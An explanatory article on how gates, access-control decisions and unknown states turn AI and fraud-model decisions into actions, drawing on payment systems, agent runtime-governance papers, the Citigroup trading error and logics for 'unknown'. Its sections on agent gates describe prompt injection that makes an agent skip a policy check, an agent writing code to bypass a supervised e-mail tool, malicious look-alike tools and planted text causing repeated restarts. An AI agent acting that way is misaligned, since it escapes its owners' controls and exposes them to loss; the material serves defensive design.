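# Blocking, Allowing or Marking as Unknown: How Downstream Systems Act on AI Decisions, and How the Signals Fail

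## What lies between an AI decision and the action that follows?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide, or help to decide, whether a bank makes a payment, whether a car drives on and whether a police force sends officers to an address. A decision takes effect only when a second, downstream system acts on it. Payment software moves the money, a brake controller slows the car or a dispatcher sends the patrol. A message between the two systems indicates whether the downstream system may act. Access control, distributed computing and safety engineering all deal with such messages, largely in separate vocabularies. All three face the problem that the action sometimes does not match the decision.

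### One payment, from score to money

In a hypothetical example, a thief copies the number of a payment card that an engineering firm gave to an employee and uses it to order a $900 camera from an online shop. The shop's request travels over a card network to the processor, the company that runs the cards for the firm. The steps from here on follow *Issuing authorizations*, documentation from Stripe, a payments company that acts as such a processor. The processor first checks that the card is active, that the firm's balance covers the purchase and that the amount is within the firm's spending limits. It then sends a request to the firm's server and waits up to two seconds for a reply.

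On that server, a fraud model gives the payment a risk score of 82 on a scale from 0 to 99. This score is the model output, and a rule turns it into a decision. The firm approves payments that score below 65, declines those that score 75 or more, and has a person review the ones in between, so the decision here is to decline. (The firm is invented, but its thresholds come from Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, where 65 marks elevated risk and 75 marks high risk for payments that shops receive.)

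Someone who sees only a model's score cannot tell what the system decided, because separate rules determine the action and can conflict with the score. Stripe's *Rules reference* describes a system for shops in which allow rules run before block rules, and the first allow rule that matches ends the evaluation. A shop that allows every payment under $10 will therefore accept an $8 payment even if the model gives it a risk score of 95. Missing data can also change the outcome, because any comparison with a missing value counts as false. A rule that blocks buyers from a certain e-mail domain does nothing if the shop never collected the address.

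The firm's server now replies with a short message in which the field "approved" is set to false. This is the state signal, the message that tells a downstream system whether an action is allowed, blocked or undecided. The processor is the gate, the component that lets an action through, refuses it or holds it, depending on the state signal. It passes the refusal to the card network, the shop's checkout page shows that the card has failed, and the $900 stays where it is. Network security also separates deciding from enforcing. The *Glossary* for the guide to "zero trust" networks from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a policy decision point, which computes whether someone may have access, from a policy enforcement point, which applies the answer.

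If the score had been 30, the firm would have approved and the action, a card payment, would have begun. Card payments have two stages. The U.S. Treasury's *How CAS Works*, on the card service for federal agencies, separates authorisation, which sends the seller an approval or a refusal, from clearing and settlement, which settles the accounts. On approval, the processor only sets aside $900 of the firm's balance. The money leaves when the shop claims it, a step called capture. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, this normally happens within 24 hours, though hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days.

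The firm cannot withdraw its approval while it waits for the shop to capture the payment. Spending limits, real-time checks and the card's status affect only authorisation, and Stripe states that captures of approved authorisations always succeed. The commit point is the moment after which the system that took an action can no longer withdraw it. For the firm, that moment is the approval, which may come weeks before the money moves. An approval eventually expires, and the processor then returns the $900 to the firm's balance, but Stripe lists a full capture after expiry among the possible sequences. The shop's commit point comes later, when it captures the payment. Before then it can cancel the payment, but afterwards it can only send a refund, which is a new payment in the other direction.

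### Allow, block, unknown and hold

An allow is a state signal that the action may go ahead, and a block is one that it may not. The state is unknown when no valid allow or block exists, for example because the model crashed, the reviewer is still reading, or the message has not arrived. Holding the action, which means keeping it waiting until a decision arrives, is only one possible response to an unknown state. Stripe marks a shop's payment as "unknown" when an error makes the risk evaluation fail and as "not assessed" when, for example, the shop has opted out of evaluation. Its sample records for both show a payment that went through.

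Suppose the camera had scored 70. The firm would want a person to review the payment, but the "approved" field takes only true or false and the processor waits only two seconds, so the firm has to approve or decline without a review. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* describes a feature close to a hold, still in preview, in which the firm declines the payment and the cardholder receives a text message that makes a second attempt possible.

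The shop has more options. It can authorise the $900, have an employee review the order, and capture the payment only if the employee approves. Stripe's *Review uncaptured payments* explains the steps. This is a true hold, but it expires. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* lists a limit of seven days for most online card payments and two days for most in-person payments. After that, the funds go back to the buyer and the payment's status changes to cancelled. If no employee reviews the order in time, it is effectively blocked without anyone having decided to block it.

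### Block, halt, override and revocation

In everyday speech, "stop" can mean a block, which comes before the action, like the refusal of the camera, or a halt, which is an order to end activity already under way. Suppose the thief makes five purchases within ten minutes, and the first two score low enough to pass. The firm then notices and freezes the card. The processor refuses the other three purchases, but the first two are past their commit point, so the shops still collect payment a day later.

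An override is a later decision, by a person or another system, that replaces an earlier one. If the employee, rather than a thief, had ordered the camera, she could phone to explain, and an analyst could change the decline to an approval. That would correct the firm's records, but she would still have to order again because the declined request is closed. Similarly, when a shop puts a wrongly blocked customer on its allow list, Stripe lets that customer's future payments past the fraud check but does not retry the blocked one.

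Revocation means withdrawing a permission or an alert that has already gone out. An override can happen in one place, but a revocation has to reach every place that received the old signal. For example, if a shop refunds a payment and marks it as fraudulent, Stripe adds the buyer's e-mail address and card to the shop's block lists. If the report turns out to be mistaken, somebody has to correct the payment's record and also remove both entries from the lists and from any copies that other systems have made.

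### When the check fails, and when the AI is the buyer

A gate also needs a rule for when the check itself fails. It fails open if it then lets actions through, and it fails closed if it refuses them. When the firm's server does not answer within two seconds, the processor approves or declines according to a setting the firm chose beforehand. The limit varies by company, and Increase's *Real-time decisions* gives customers four seconds for a card authorisation. One system can also default to approval in some cases and refusal in others. Without sending the firm a request, Stripe approves a payment if the firm has connected no server and Stripe itself finds no reason to decline, and it declines a payment if the balance is too low.

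When an AI system takes the action itself, it also matters whether a limit is set in-band or out-of-band. Suppose the firm lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, buy office supplies with one of the cards. The firm could write a $200 limit into the agent's instructions. This is an in-band signal, which goes through the AI system's own input and works only if the agent complies. The firm could also set the limit at the processor. This is an out-of-band signal, which uses a separate channel and does not depend on the agent's compliance. If the agent tries to buy a $900 camera, the processor will decline the payment whatever the agent's reasons were.

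### A correct decision and a wrong action

In the example of the thief, the score is 82 and the decision to decline is correct, but the thief can still get the camera. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for analysing hazards in engineered systems, treats the route from a controller to the thing it controls as a separate source of danger. In its running example, an aircraft's brake controller can send the right command and the wheels may still not brake. The command may never arrive, or may arrive late or garbled, or an earlier command may have switched the brakes to an alternate mode that bypasses the controller. Each of these failures has a counterpart in the payment.

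The firm's reply can get lost. If the processor receives no answer within two seconds, it applies the preset. If the preset is to approve, the payment goes through even though the firm's log shows a decline. The *STPA Handbook* describes a common flaw in which a controller assumes its earlier commands took effect, especially where no feedback exists. Stripe does provide feedback. It sends a second message with the outcome that applied and records a reason code, including one for timeouts. A firm that compares those outcomes with its log will find the discrepancy, but by then the approval is past its commit point, and the firm can only ask the shop to cancel.

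Even when the model, the rule and the network all work, the reply may arrive after 2.4 seconds, when the gate has already acted. At Increase, the deadline covers fetching the payment details, running the decision logic and sending the answer, so a more accurate model that needs an extra second can make the outcome worse. Messages without such a tight deadline can be days late. Stripe's *Manage webhook endpoints* describes automatic retries of undelivered messages for up to three days, which is longer than most in-person holds last. A shop waiting to hear that a reviewer has approved a payment may get the message after the hold has expired, when it can no longer capture the money.

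A signal can also arrive on time and still fail because the receiver misreads it. If the firm's reply has an invalid version number in its header, Stripe treats it as an error and falls back on preset rules, even though the body contains the word "false". People misread signals too. A shop's warehouse manager who sees "review" beside an order could well assume that the money is on hold, but under Stripe's review rules the payment still goes through, and the review is only a second check. If the shop has left the payment uncaptured, an employee could make the opposite mistake and assume that approving the review collects the money. Stripe warns that approval does not capture the charge, so the shop may never receive the payment.

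Finally, the action may take a path that has no gate, or one whose gate isn't the firm's. When a card issuer is unreachable, the card network can still decide on payments. Visa's *Smarter STIP* describes this stand-in processing, in which the network approves or declines on the issuing bank's behalf, using either rules fixed in advance or a model trained to imitate the bank's own decisions. Something similar can happen to the camera payment if the processor doesn't answer the network in time. The network may approve a payment that the processor has declined, and Stripe tells firms to treat such a payment as approved. Stripe sets no money aside for it, but the shop may still capture it.

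A preset of "decline" at the processor would have saved the $900 when the reply was lost, late or misread. It doesn't affect the network's decision, which follows the network's own settings or model. Firms with their own range of card numbers can also arrange rules for the network's decisions, but they have to know that the network can make them.

### What "reliably" means

To call a signal reliable is to make a claim about how often, within what time and under which faults the action matches the current decision. In symbols, let D be the decision, A the action at the commit point, d the time that a signal is allowed to take, and F the set of faults that the system has to withstand. The reliability is then

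r = P(A matches D | D has stood for at least d at the commit point, and only faults in F occur).

The definition includes the delay d because signals take time to arrive, and a decision that changes a millisecond before the commit point cannot count against the gate. When the state is unknown, a match means that the gate did what its owner specified for that case.

Blocks and allows need separate figures for how often the action matches the decision, because a single percentage can hide missed blocks. In an invented example, the firm's cards produce a million requests a year, its rule would decline 2% of them, and its server fails to answer in time for 0.1%, or 1,000 requests. If the late answers are spread evenly, 20 of those 1,000 requests should have been declined and 980 approved. A gate that fails open lets through the 20 bad payments, so the action matches the decision 99.998% of the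 time. A gate that fails closed refuses the 980 good payments, so the action matches 99.902% of the time. Failing open has the higher overall figure, but it lets through one in every thousand payments that the firm meant to stop, while failing closed lets through none.

Safety engineers write requirements in this form. The *STPA Handbook* cites one from aviation, that the loss of all wheel braking during landing or a rejected take-off should occur less than five times in ten million flights. The handbook objects that such figures may have been reasonable when brakes consisted almost entirely of hardware with known failure rates, but nobody can ensure that a system full of software meets them. The payment example has the same weakness because it assumes that late answers are "spread evenly". A thief who finds a way to slow down the firm's server can choose which answers come late, and the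 0.1% measured on ordinary days then no longer limits the losses.

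## Where must a gate sit for a block to hold?

A block holds only if every route to the action passes through the gate. In the payment example, the card network could approve a purchase that the processor had declined, because the network provided a second route to the money. Computer security has called this condition complete mediation since 1975. It originally applied to stored information, and required the system to check every access to every object for authority. This includes access during start-up, crash recovery, maintenance and shutdown, when designers easily forget to apply the normal rules. It also includes repeated requests, so a system that stores an earlier approval to save time has to update it when the permission changes. Otherwise, the system may keep allowing access that is no longer permitted.

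Complete mediation is a requirement on the policy enforcement point, not on the decision point behind it. However good the engineering firm's fraud model becomes, a purchase that never reaches the enforcement point will still go through. In network security, the enforcement point traditionally sits between a user and a resource such as a database. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) moves it to the tool call, the request by which an AI agent asks other software to send an e-mail, place an order or read a file. A gateway in front of the tools receives each proposed call and forwards only the permitted ones, so it can stop an agent from moving money even if the agent is allowed to read the account.

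### Checks that an agent can skip

Suppose the firm gives its purchasing agent a tool for looking up the spending policy and tells the agent to use it before each purchase. This is another in-band signal. The agent may lose track of the instruction during a long task, or it may read a web page where an attacker has planted text telling it to skip the check (prompt injection). Now suppose instead that a gateway holds the card number and adds it only to purchases the policy permits. The policy is the same, but the agent can't pay without going through the gateway.

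Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, judge common controls by this standard. Instructions in a prompt only make a bad action less likely. Withholding the e-mail tool prevents all e-mails, including legitimate ones. Checks inside the agent's own program, which Kaptein and colleagues call self-regulation, run under the agent's authority, and an agent that can write code could bypass the supervised e-mail tool by writing a function that sends e-mail directly.

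A check inside the program can also be strong, provided it is isolated, meaning that the program cannot alter it or jump over it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes prototypes that inserted a monitor's code into the program it policed, along with variables that only the inserted code could reach. Isolation is possible when a program's code is fixed before it starts, but probably not when an agent writes and runs new code as it goes, unless something outside the agent confines that code.

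The designer also has to find every route to the blocked action. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way of sending one, including ways buried deep in the system. With AI agents, some of these routes lie inside the tools. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) built a malicious variant of each of eight harmless tools, with the same visible function and description. A gate that reads only the name and arguments of a call cannot tell such a pair apart. ToolGuardian therefore vets each tool before an agent may use it, and later authorises individual calls. Using evidence from descriptions, operating-system activity and trial runs, the vetting rules classified 14 of the 16 tools correctly (88%). The reported score for detecting malicious tools implies that both errors were malicious tools that the rules approved. Adding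 source-code inspection exposed more risky behaviour but also made the rules reject more of the harmless tools.

### What a gate can enforce

Even a gate that no action can avoid is unable to enforce every rule. Schneider studied monitors that check each step of a running program and stop the program before a forbidden step, as firewalls and most operating-system protections do. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, rules of the form "this never happens". Let σ be a run of the program and σ[..i] its first i steps. A rule P is a safety property if

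whenever σ violates P, there is some i such that every continuation of σ[..i] also violates P.

Each violation occurs at a definite step, and nothing later can repair it. Schneider's example is a rule that a program must not send anything after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to "file read" when the program first reads a file, and from then on it stops the program if it tries to send anything.

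A rule that something eventually happens is a liveness property, and a monitor of this kind cannot enforce it. Schneider imagines a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except serve that customer, but it cannot make the seller serve, because the seller can do nothing. The service may still come however long the customer has waited, so the monitor can never detect a violation.

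Adding a deadline makes the violation definite without making the rule enforceable, since no monitor can stop the clock. In 2012 Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this point into the theory. They separate controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent, from actions that it can only observe. A rule is enforceable only if every violation comes about through a controllable action. They give two examples:

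- After a failed attempt to log in, nobody may log in for three units of time. The monitor can prevent neither the failure nor the passing of time, but it can refuse the login, so it can enforce the rule.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time. The event that breaks this rule is a tick of the clock. The monitor can record the violation but cannot prevent it.

For the engineering firm, approving a card payment is controllable, but the shop's later capture of the money is only observable. The firm can therefore enforce a rule that it never approves more than $200, but not a rule that no shop ever collects more than $200 from an approved payment. It also cannot enforce a rule that its server always answers within two seconds. A gate that fails closed replaces that deadline with a rule the firm can enforce, which is that no payment goes ahead without a valid approval.

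The exchange leaves no protection for an employee waiting for a legitimate order. Schneider points out that forbidding additional runs never breaks a safety property, so a gate that refused every purchase would satisfy the new rule.

Basin and colleagues also consider a system that asks the monitor for permission and acts on the answer, instead of having its actions intercepted. In their model, this works as well as interception because the system always asks and obeys. The purchasing agent, whose policy tool is optional, is not guaranteed to do either.

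### How current gates decide

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a program that runs AI agents and checks each tool call a model proposes. They write the decision as a function,

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}.

T stands for the available tools, A for the arguments of the call, Σ for the state of the run and P for the policy. ALLOW lets the call run. PROMPT holds it until a person or the surrounding application confirms it. After DENY, the model receives a message about the refusal and can propose something else.

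The policy consists of layers, which the program goes through in a fixed order:

1. Built-in safety checks deny calls that are never acceptable.
2. If the run is in read-only mode, the program denies any tool that can change something.
3. Deny rules for this particular run come next.
4. The owner's general rules follow, and the first one that matches decides.
5. The rules of the chosen mode of operation work in the same way.
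6. If nothing has matched, the program prompts for tools marked as needing confirmation and allows the rest.

The top three layers can only refuse, so no permission in a lower layer can override their refusals. The last layer permits more than it appears to. Jin and colleagues want unclear cases to fail closed, and the program does reject unknown tools. But if a developer registers a risky tool and forgets to mark it as needing confirmation, a call that matches no rule will run. Security designers have long recommended the opposite default, refusing anything that no rule permits. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly without anyone noticing.

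### When two rules conflict

Suppose the firm writes two rules for its purchasing agent. The supplier rule allows any purchase from an approved supplier, and the limit rule denies any purchase above $200. The agent proposes to buy a $900 camera from an approved supplier, so both rules match.

| Arrangement of the rules | Result for the $900 camera |
|---|---|
| Both among the owner's general rules, supplier rule on top | ALLOW |
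| Both among the owner's general rules, limit rule on top | DENY |
| Limit rule among the deny rules for the run, supplier rule among the general rules | DENY |
| Strictest decision wins, in any order | DENY |

Both rules have the same wording in the top two rows. An employee who adds the supplier rule at the top of the list, perhaps to stop the agent asking about printer paper, switches off the spending limit for every approved supplier.

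The strictest-wins method in the last row comes from *LivePI* (2026), whose gate ranks its decisions as allow < review < block and applies the strictest one that any rule produces. This agrees with Schneider's result that several monitors watching the same program jointly enforce all of their policies, whatever the order. An ordered list doesn't guarantee this, because one broad permission can cancel every prohibition below it.

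An ordered list does make exceptions easy. If the firm wants this one camera, it can put a narrow permission at the top. Under strictest-wins, that permission would have no effect, and somebody would have to rewrite the limit rule. *MetaPermit* (2026) uses an ordered list with important refusals near the top. In its worked example, a user asks an agent to send a refund, and an attacker tries to divert the money. The gate denies the call with the attacker's recipient because it matches the fourth rule. The call with the correct account and amount doesn't match that rule and reaches a permission further down, so the agent can still use the same money-transfer tool for the real refund.

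The two methods can also work together. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) adds a prohibition layer that removes one of two permissions if the pair would be dangerous together, regardless of what the previous layer decided. A layer that can only refuse seems safer for limits that must hold without exception, with ordered lists used for everything else.

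Neither method helps if the relevant rule never matches. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a gate with rules about consequences such as spending and deleting, where the strictest matching rule wins. A language model assigns each tool to these categories from its description. On 100 new tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous, the model's full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69%, and its main label matched for 90%. The gate asks the user when the model reports low confidence or the labelling fails. But if the model confidently labels a deletion tool as harmless, a rule against deleting anything will not apply to it.

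### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Some violations do not show up in any single call. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a customer database and then sends an e-mail outside the company. Each action may be routine, but the sequence could be a data leak, and a gate that ignores the agent's history cannot detect it. Schneider's two-state monitor from 2000, with "database read" in place of "file read", would block this sequence, but it would also block a harmless e-mail about lunch. Schneider explains that a monitor cannot separate the two cases exactly. Whether information flowed from the database into the message depends on what the program would have sent if the data had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. It therefore has to enforce a stricter rule than its owner wants.

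More detailed histories allow narrower rules. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a user who asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, which would allow payments of any amount to any account. Sapien's policy instead requires the agent to fetch the list of transactions first, then permits a payment only if its recipient and amount appear in that list as a sender and an amount. A language model writes this policy before the task begins, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text planted in an e-mail or a web page cannot influence the rules.

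Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies against an agent that an attacker fully controlled. The policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks, and 62–85% in Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. On Toolathlon, they ruled out about twice as many attacks as a list of permitted tools did. These figures depend on every call passing through the gate and on the tools behaving as documented, which the malicious variants in ToolGuardian do not. Schneider's limit also applies. If an attacker persuades the agent to abandon the task, the agent makes no forbidden call, so Sapien does not intervene.

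Other rules need a running total. If the only limit is $200 per purchase, the firm's agent could still spend $900 in five purchases of $180. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which planted text makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. The paper's gate counts quantities across the whole task, such as e-mails sent or money spent, and blocks a call that would break a limit stated in the user's request.

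RATION treats unusual behaviour more gently. If a task involves more tool calls than 95% of similar past tasks did, the gate holds the next call and prompts the agent to reconsider. Each intervention raises the threshold by half, so after three it is almost 3.4 times its original level, and a persistent agent can make many more calls. The system as a whole cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest of four benchmarks, and to at most 1.4% on the other three.

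### Warnings and hard blocks

A prompt to a person stops an action only if the person refuses. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In that group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, about 60% of all the unrequested actions. Users had personally approved 133 of those 148, so the "ask" rules did not work as blocks. People who had no standing rules and reviewed every action individually blocked 20 percentage points more of the unrequested actions. The designs differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show why.

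A trading error at Citigroup's London business on 2 May 2022 showed the difference between a warning and a block. The error was a trader's typing mistake, carried out by conventional software rather than AI. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, the trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. A price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1, and the field that the trader checked showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

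The order system had soft blocks, which a trader could override, and hard blocks, which a trader could not. It displayed 711 messages of both kinds in one window, with 18 lines visible at a time. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down, and then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that gave the remaining total as about $196 billion. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the regulator responsible for the soundness of banks, counts 65 hard blocks among the 711 messages. The FCA's figures show what each control achieved:

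| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered them | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped them | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading system suspended them during execution | 242 | $163bn |
| They remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the basket 14 minutes after sending it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and several European stock indices had briefly dropped. The firm lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million.

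The hard blocks worked as designed, but they applied to individual orders rather than to the basket's total. Each order was limited to $2 billion, and the average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. London had only a soft block, set at $100 million, and because of the missing prices its warning did not state the total. This is the same gap as in the agent's five purchases of $180.

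Citigroup's controls also lacked complete mediation. The firm had a hard block on orders that were very large compared with a share's normal daily trading, but it covered only orders that bypassed the firm's trading algorithms, and the mistaken basket went through those algorithms. The FCA concluded that the same limit on that route would have cancelled every order in the basket. The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems one by one but had never followed a trade through all of them, a test that might have revealed the gap.

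Within two weeks Citigroup had extended that block to the second route and added a hard limit of $4 billion per basket in London. A basket of $3.9 billion would still pass that limit, although it would be 67 times what the trader had intended to sell. A hard limit has to be higher than the largest legitimate trade, so to catch errors below the limit, a firm depends on its other limits and on people who read the warnings.

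## What can "unknown" mean, and how do rules combine it with yes and no?

Citigroup's order software used −1 for a missing price, and the field that the trader checked did not show that the price was missing. A state signal avoids this mistake if "unknown" is one of its possible values. But a single "unknown" value for every missing answer doesn't give the gate enough information, because the right response depends on why the answer is missing.

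Suppose the engineering firm's purchasing agent orders a $150 chair, and the gate has to establish that the supplier is genuine before it pays. It could lack a valid answer for at least seven reasons:

| Why there is no valid answer | Example | What the gate needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The check never ran | Someone switched off the supplier check last month | That nobody has looked, and whether the check can still run |
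| The check ran and failed | The program crashed on a foreign address | Which part failed, and whether a second attempt could succeed |
| The check timed out | The bank did not reply within two seconds | Whether a reply may still come, and which order it would belong to |
| No rule applies | The firm has rules for computers and paper but none for furniture | That the evaluation is complete and somebody has to write a rule |
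| The evidence is insufficient | The supplier is two weeks old and has no trading history | Which further facts would settle the question, and who has them |
| Sources conflict | The company register lists the supplier as active, the bank as closed | Both answers, with their sources and dates |
| The answer is out of date | The supplier has changed owners since the firm approved it | The date of the answer, and how long it remains valid |

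Repeating the check may help after a crash or a timeout, but not when no rule applies. Two sources that disagree will probably still disagree a second later. If an AI model abstains, meaning it declines to decide, the gate needs new evidence rather than another attempt with the same data. An out-of-date answer is the hardest to notice because the message still reads "allow".

### Kleene's tables

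Most decisions rest on several checks, so a gate also needs a way to combine an unknown with the answers it does have. The mathematician Stephen Kleene worked out a method for this while studying computations that may never return a result. These are his tables for AND and OR:

| AND | true | unknown | false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | unknown | false |
| **unknown** | unknown | unknown | false |
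| **false** | false | false | false |

| OR | true | unknown | false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | true | true |
| **unknown** | true | unknown | unknown |
| **false** | true | unknown | false |

With 1 for true, ½ for unknown and 0 for false, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* reduces the tables to arithmetic:

x AND y = min(x, y), x OR y = max(x, y), NOT x = 1 − x.

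An unknown matters only if it could change the result. Suppose the firm requires an approved supplier AND a price of at most $200. A $900 camera breaks the price limit, so the whole condition is false whether or not the supplier is approved. The $150 chair meets the limit, so an unknown supplier leaves the whole condition unknown. The strictest-wins gate in LivePI, which ranks "review" between "allow" and "block", computes the same AND table, with "allow" for true, "review" for unknown and "block" for false.

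Kleene also drew up a second, weak pair of tables, in which any unknown input makes the whole result unknown. Paoli and St. John (2024), in *Editorial Introduction*, describe this third value as infectious. Weak tables suit cases where one bad input makes the whole calculation meaningless, but they are risky in a gate. An attacker who could crash the supplier check would make the combined result "unknown" even though the camera returned "false", and a gate that fails open would then make the payment.

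Even the strong tables above lose some information. Suppose one rule allows purchases from suppliers in the European Union, another allows purchases from suppliers outside it, and the supplier's country is missing. Both conditions are unknown, so OR returns unknown, even though the answer would be "allow" wherever the supplier is. The tables use only the values of the two conditions, not the fact that one is the opposite of the other.

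They also use the same value for having no information and having contradictory information. The logicians Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn separated these in a logic with four values: true, false, neither and both. Belnap imagined a computer that collects statements from several users who may contradict one another. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so contradictory statements about one supplier would let the computer "prove" that every other supplier is approved. In the four-valued logic, they don't affect conclusions about other suppliers.

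Some combinations in this logic are surprising, such as "neither" AND "both" giving false. If nobody has reported the price and two sources disagree about the supplier, the source that rejects the supplier provides evidence against the combined condition, and without a price there is no complete evidence for it. A designer who wants a person to look into every conflict would have to send conflicts for review before combining the values, because the combined result is just "false".

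### One unknown, two outcomes in SQL

SQL, the standard language for databases, follows Kleene's strong tables and writes unknown as null. *Logical Operators*, in the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, shows this. The tables don't specify what the database should do when the final result is null, and SQL handles that case in two opposite ways.

Suppose the firm keeps its purchases in a table and one row has no amount. The condition "amount ≤ 200" is then null for that row. If the condition is in a WHERE filter, which selects rows for a report, the database leaves the row out. Oracle's *WHERE Clause* describes this for one of Oracle's databases, which keeps a row only if the condition is not false, empty or null. If the same condition is in a CHECK constraint, which restricts what people may enter, the database accepts the row. PostgreSQL's *Constraints* explains that a CHECK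 constraint is satisfied if its condition is true or null.

| Value of "amount ≤ 200" | WHERE filter | CHECK constraint |
|---|---|---|
| true | keeps the row | accepts the row |
| false | drops the row | rejects the row |
| null | drops the row | accepts the row |

The purchase without an amount therefore passes the constraint meant to enforce the spending limit, but is left out of the report of purchases within the limit. It is also left out of a report of purchases above the limit, because negating null gives null. An auditor who adds up the two reports will count fewer purchases than the firm made.

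The lenient constraint can be useful. In one of PostgreSQL's examples, a product's discounted price must be lower than its regular price. A product that isn't on sale has no discounted price, and the database should still accept it. But an employee who forgets to enter the discount produces the same null, so the constraint cannot distinguish a discount that doesn't apply from one that nobody entered. Microsoft's *Unique constraints and check constraints* warns that nulls might override a constraint for this reason. PostgreSQL's remedy is a separate NOT NULL constraint that rejects missing values, which its manual recommends for most columns.

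### Four results in XACML

Access control has a more detailed vocabulary. XACML 3.0, a standard from the industry body OASIS for writing access rules and evaluating requests against them, has four results:

- Permit: the rules permit the requested access.
- Deny: the rules deny it.
- NotApplicable: the decision point has no policy that applies to the request.
- Indeterminate: the decision point cannot evaluate the request, for example because an attribute is missing, the network failed while it was retrieving policies, or a rule divided by zero.

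An Indeterminate can come with a status code that gives the type of error. If the code is "missing-attribute", the response may list the facts the decision point lacks, and the gate can add them and resend the request. The decision point must not list anything the gate has already supplied, which prevents an endless exchange. It may also withhold the list because the list would show an attacker which facts the rules depend on.

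A missing fact does not always lead to an Indeterminate. A rule's author states whether each attribute the rule looks up must be present. If the author answers "false", a missing attribute counts as an empty list, which matches nothing. A rule that denies purchases from suppliers in a certain country would then not apply to a supplier whose country is missing. Stripe's rule about e-mail domains has the same gap.

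Indeterminate also covers conflicts. *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (2017) points to a combining method that expects exactly one applicable policy and returns Indeterminate if it finds two. Some other policy languages have a separate value for conflicts, as in Belnap and Dunn's logic. In XACML, the gate gets the same result after a crash as after a conflict between two working policies, unless the status code distinguishes them. The result also has no dedicated field for an expiry time, so a gate that stores a Permit needs another way to determine when it expires.

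The standard does not define what the basic gate does after NotApplicable or Indeterminate. It also defines a deny-biased gate, which grants access only on Permit, and a permit-biased gate, which refuses it only on Deny. The deny-biased gate treats unknowns as the WHERE filter does, and the permit-biased gate treats them as the CHECK constraint does. The bias also determines whether the gate grants access when a response includes an obligation it cannot carry out, such as a duty to log the access.

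### Why Indeterminate has three forms

XACML 2.0 had only one Indeterminate. Version 3.0 distinguishes three, according to what the failed rule or policy could have returned, as *XACML 3.0 in Answer Set Programming* (2012) explains:

- Indeterminate{D} could have been Deny but not Permit.
- Indeterminate{P} could have been Permit but not Deny.
- Indeterminate{DP} could have been either.

The argument for the split was made on an OASIS committee mailing list in 2008. A policy that contains only Deny rules can never produce a Permit, so even when evaluating it fails, the decision point can still rule out Permit. The old version also handled errors unevenly. According to a later message on an OASIS list, its permit-overrides method could return Indeterminate but its deny-overrides method never did, so an error under deny-overrides had to produce some other result.

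Deny-overrides is for cases where a refusal should take priority. In version 3.0 it works through these steps and stops at the first that fits:

1. If any rule returns Deny, the result is Deny.
2. If any returns Indeterminate{DP}, the result is Indeterminate{DP}.
3. If one returns Indeterminate{D} and another returns Permit or Indeterminate{P}, the result is Indeterminate{DP}.
4. If any returns Indeterminate{D}, the result is Indeterminate{D}.
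5. If any returns Permit, the result is Permit.
6. If any returns Indeterminate{P}, the result is Indeterminate{P}.
7. Otherwise the result is NotApplicable.

Permit-overrides is the mirror image, with Permit and Deny exchanged throughout.

Now take the order for the $150 chair and three rules:

| Rule | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permit purchases from approved suppliers | The supplier is approved | Permit |
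| Deny purchases above $200 | The price is $150 | NotApplicable |
| Deny purchases if the supplier's bank account changed in the last 30 days | The account lookup fails | Indeterminate{D} |

Under deny-overrides, the first two steps don't apply because no rule has returned Deny or Indeterminate{DP}. The third step applies because the failed account rule could have returned Deny and the supplier rule has returned Permit, so the result is Indeterminate{DP}. A deny-biased gate then blocks the chair purchase, while a permit-biased gate allows it.

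Under permit-overrides, the supplier rule's Permit immediately makes the overall result Permit. Either gate then allows the chair purchase, although the firm may be sending money to a thief's account.

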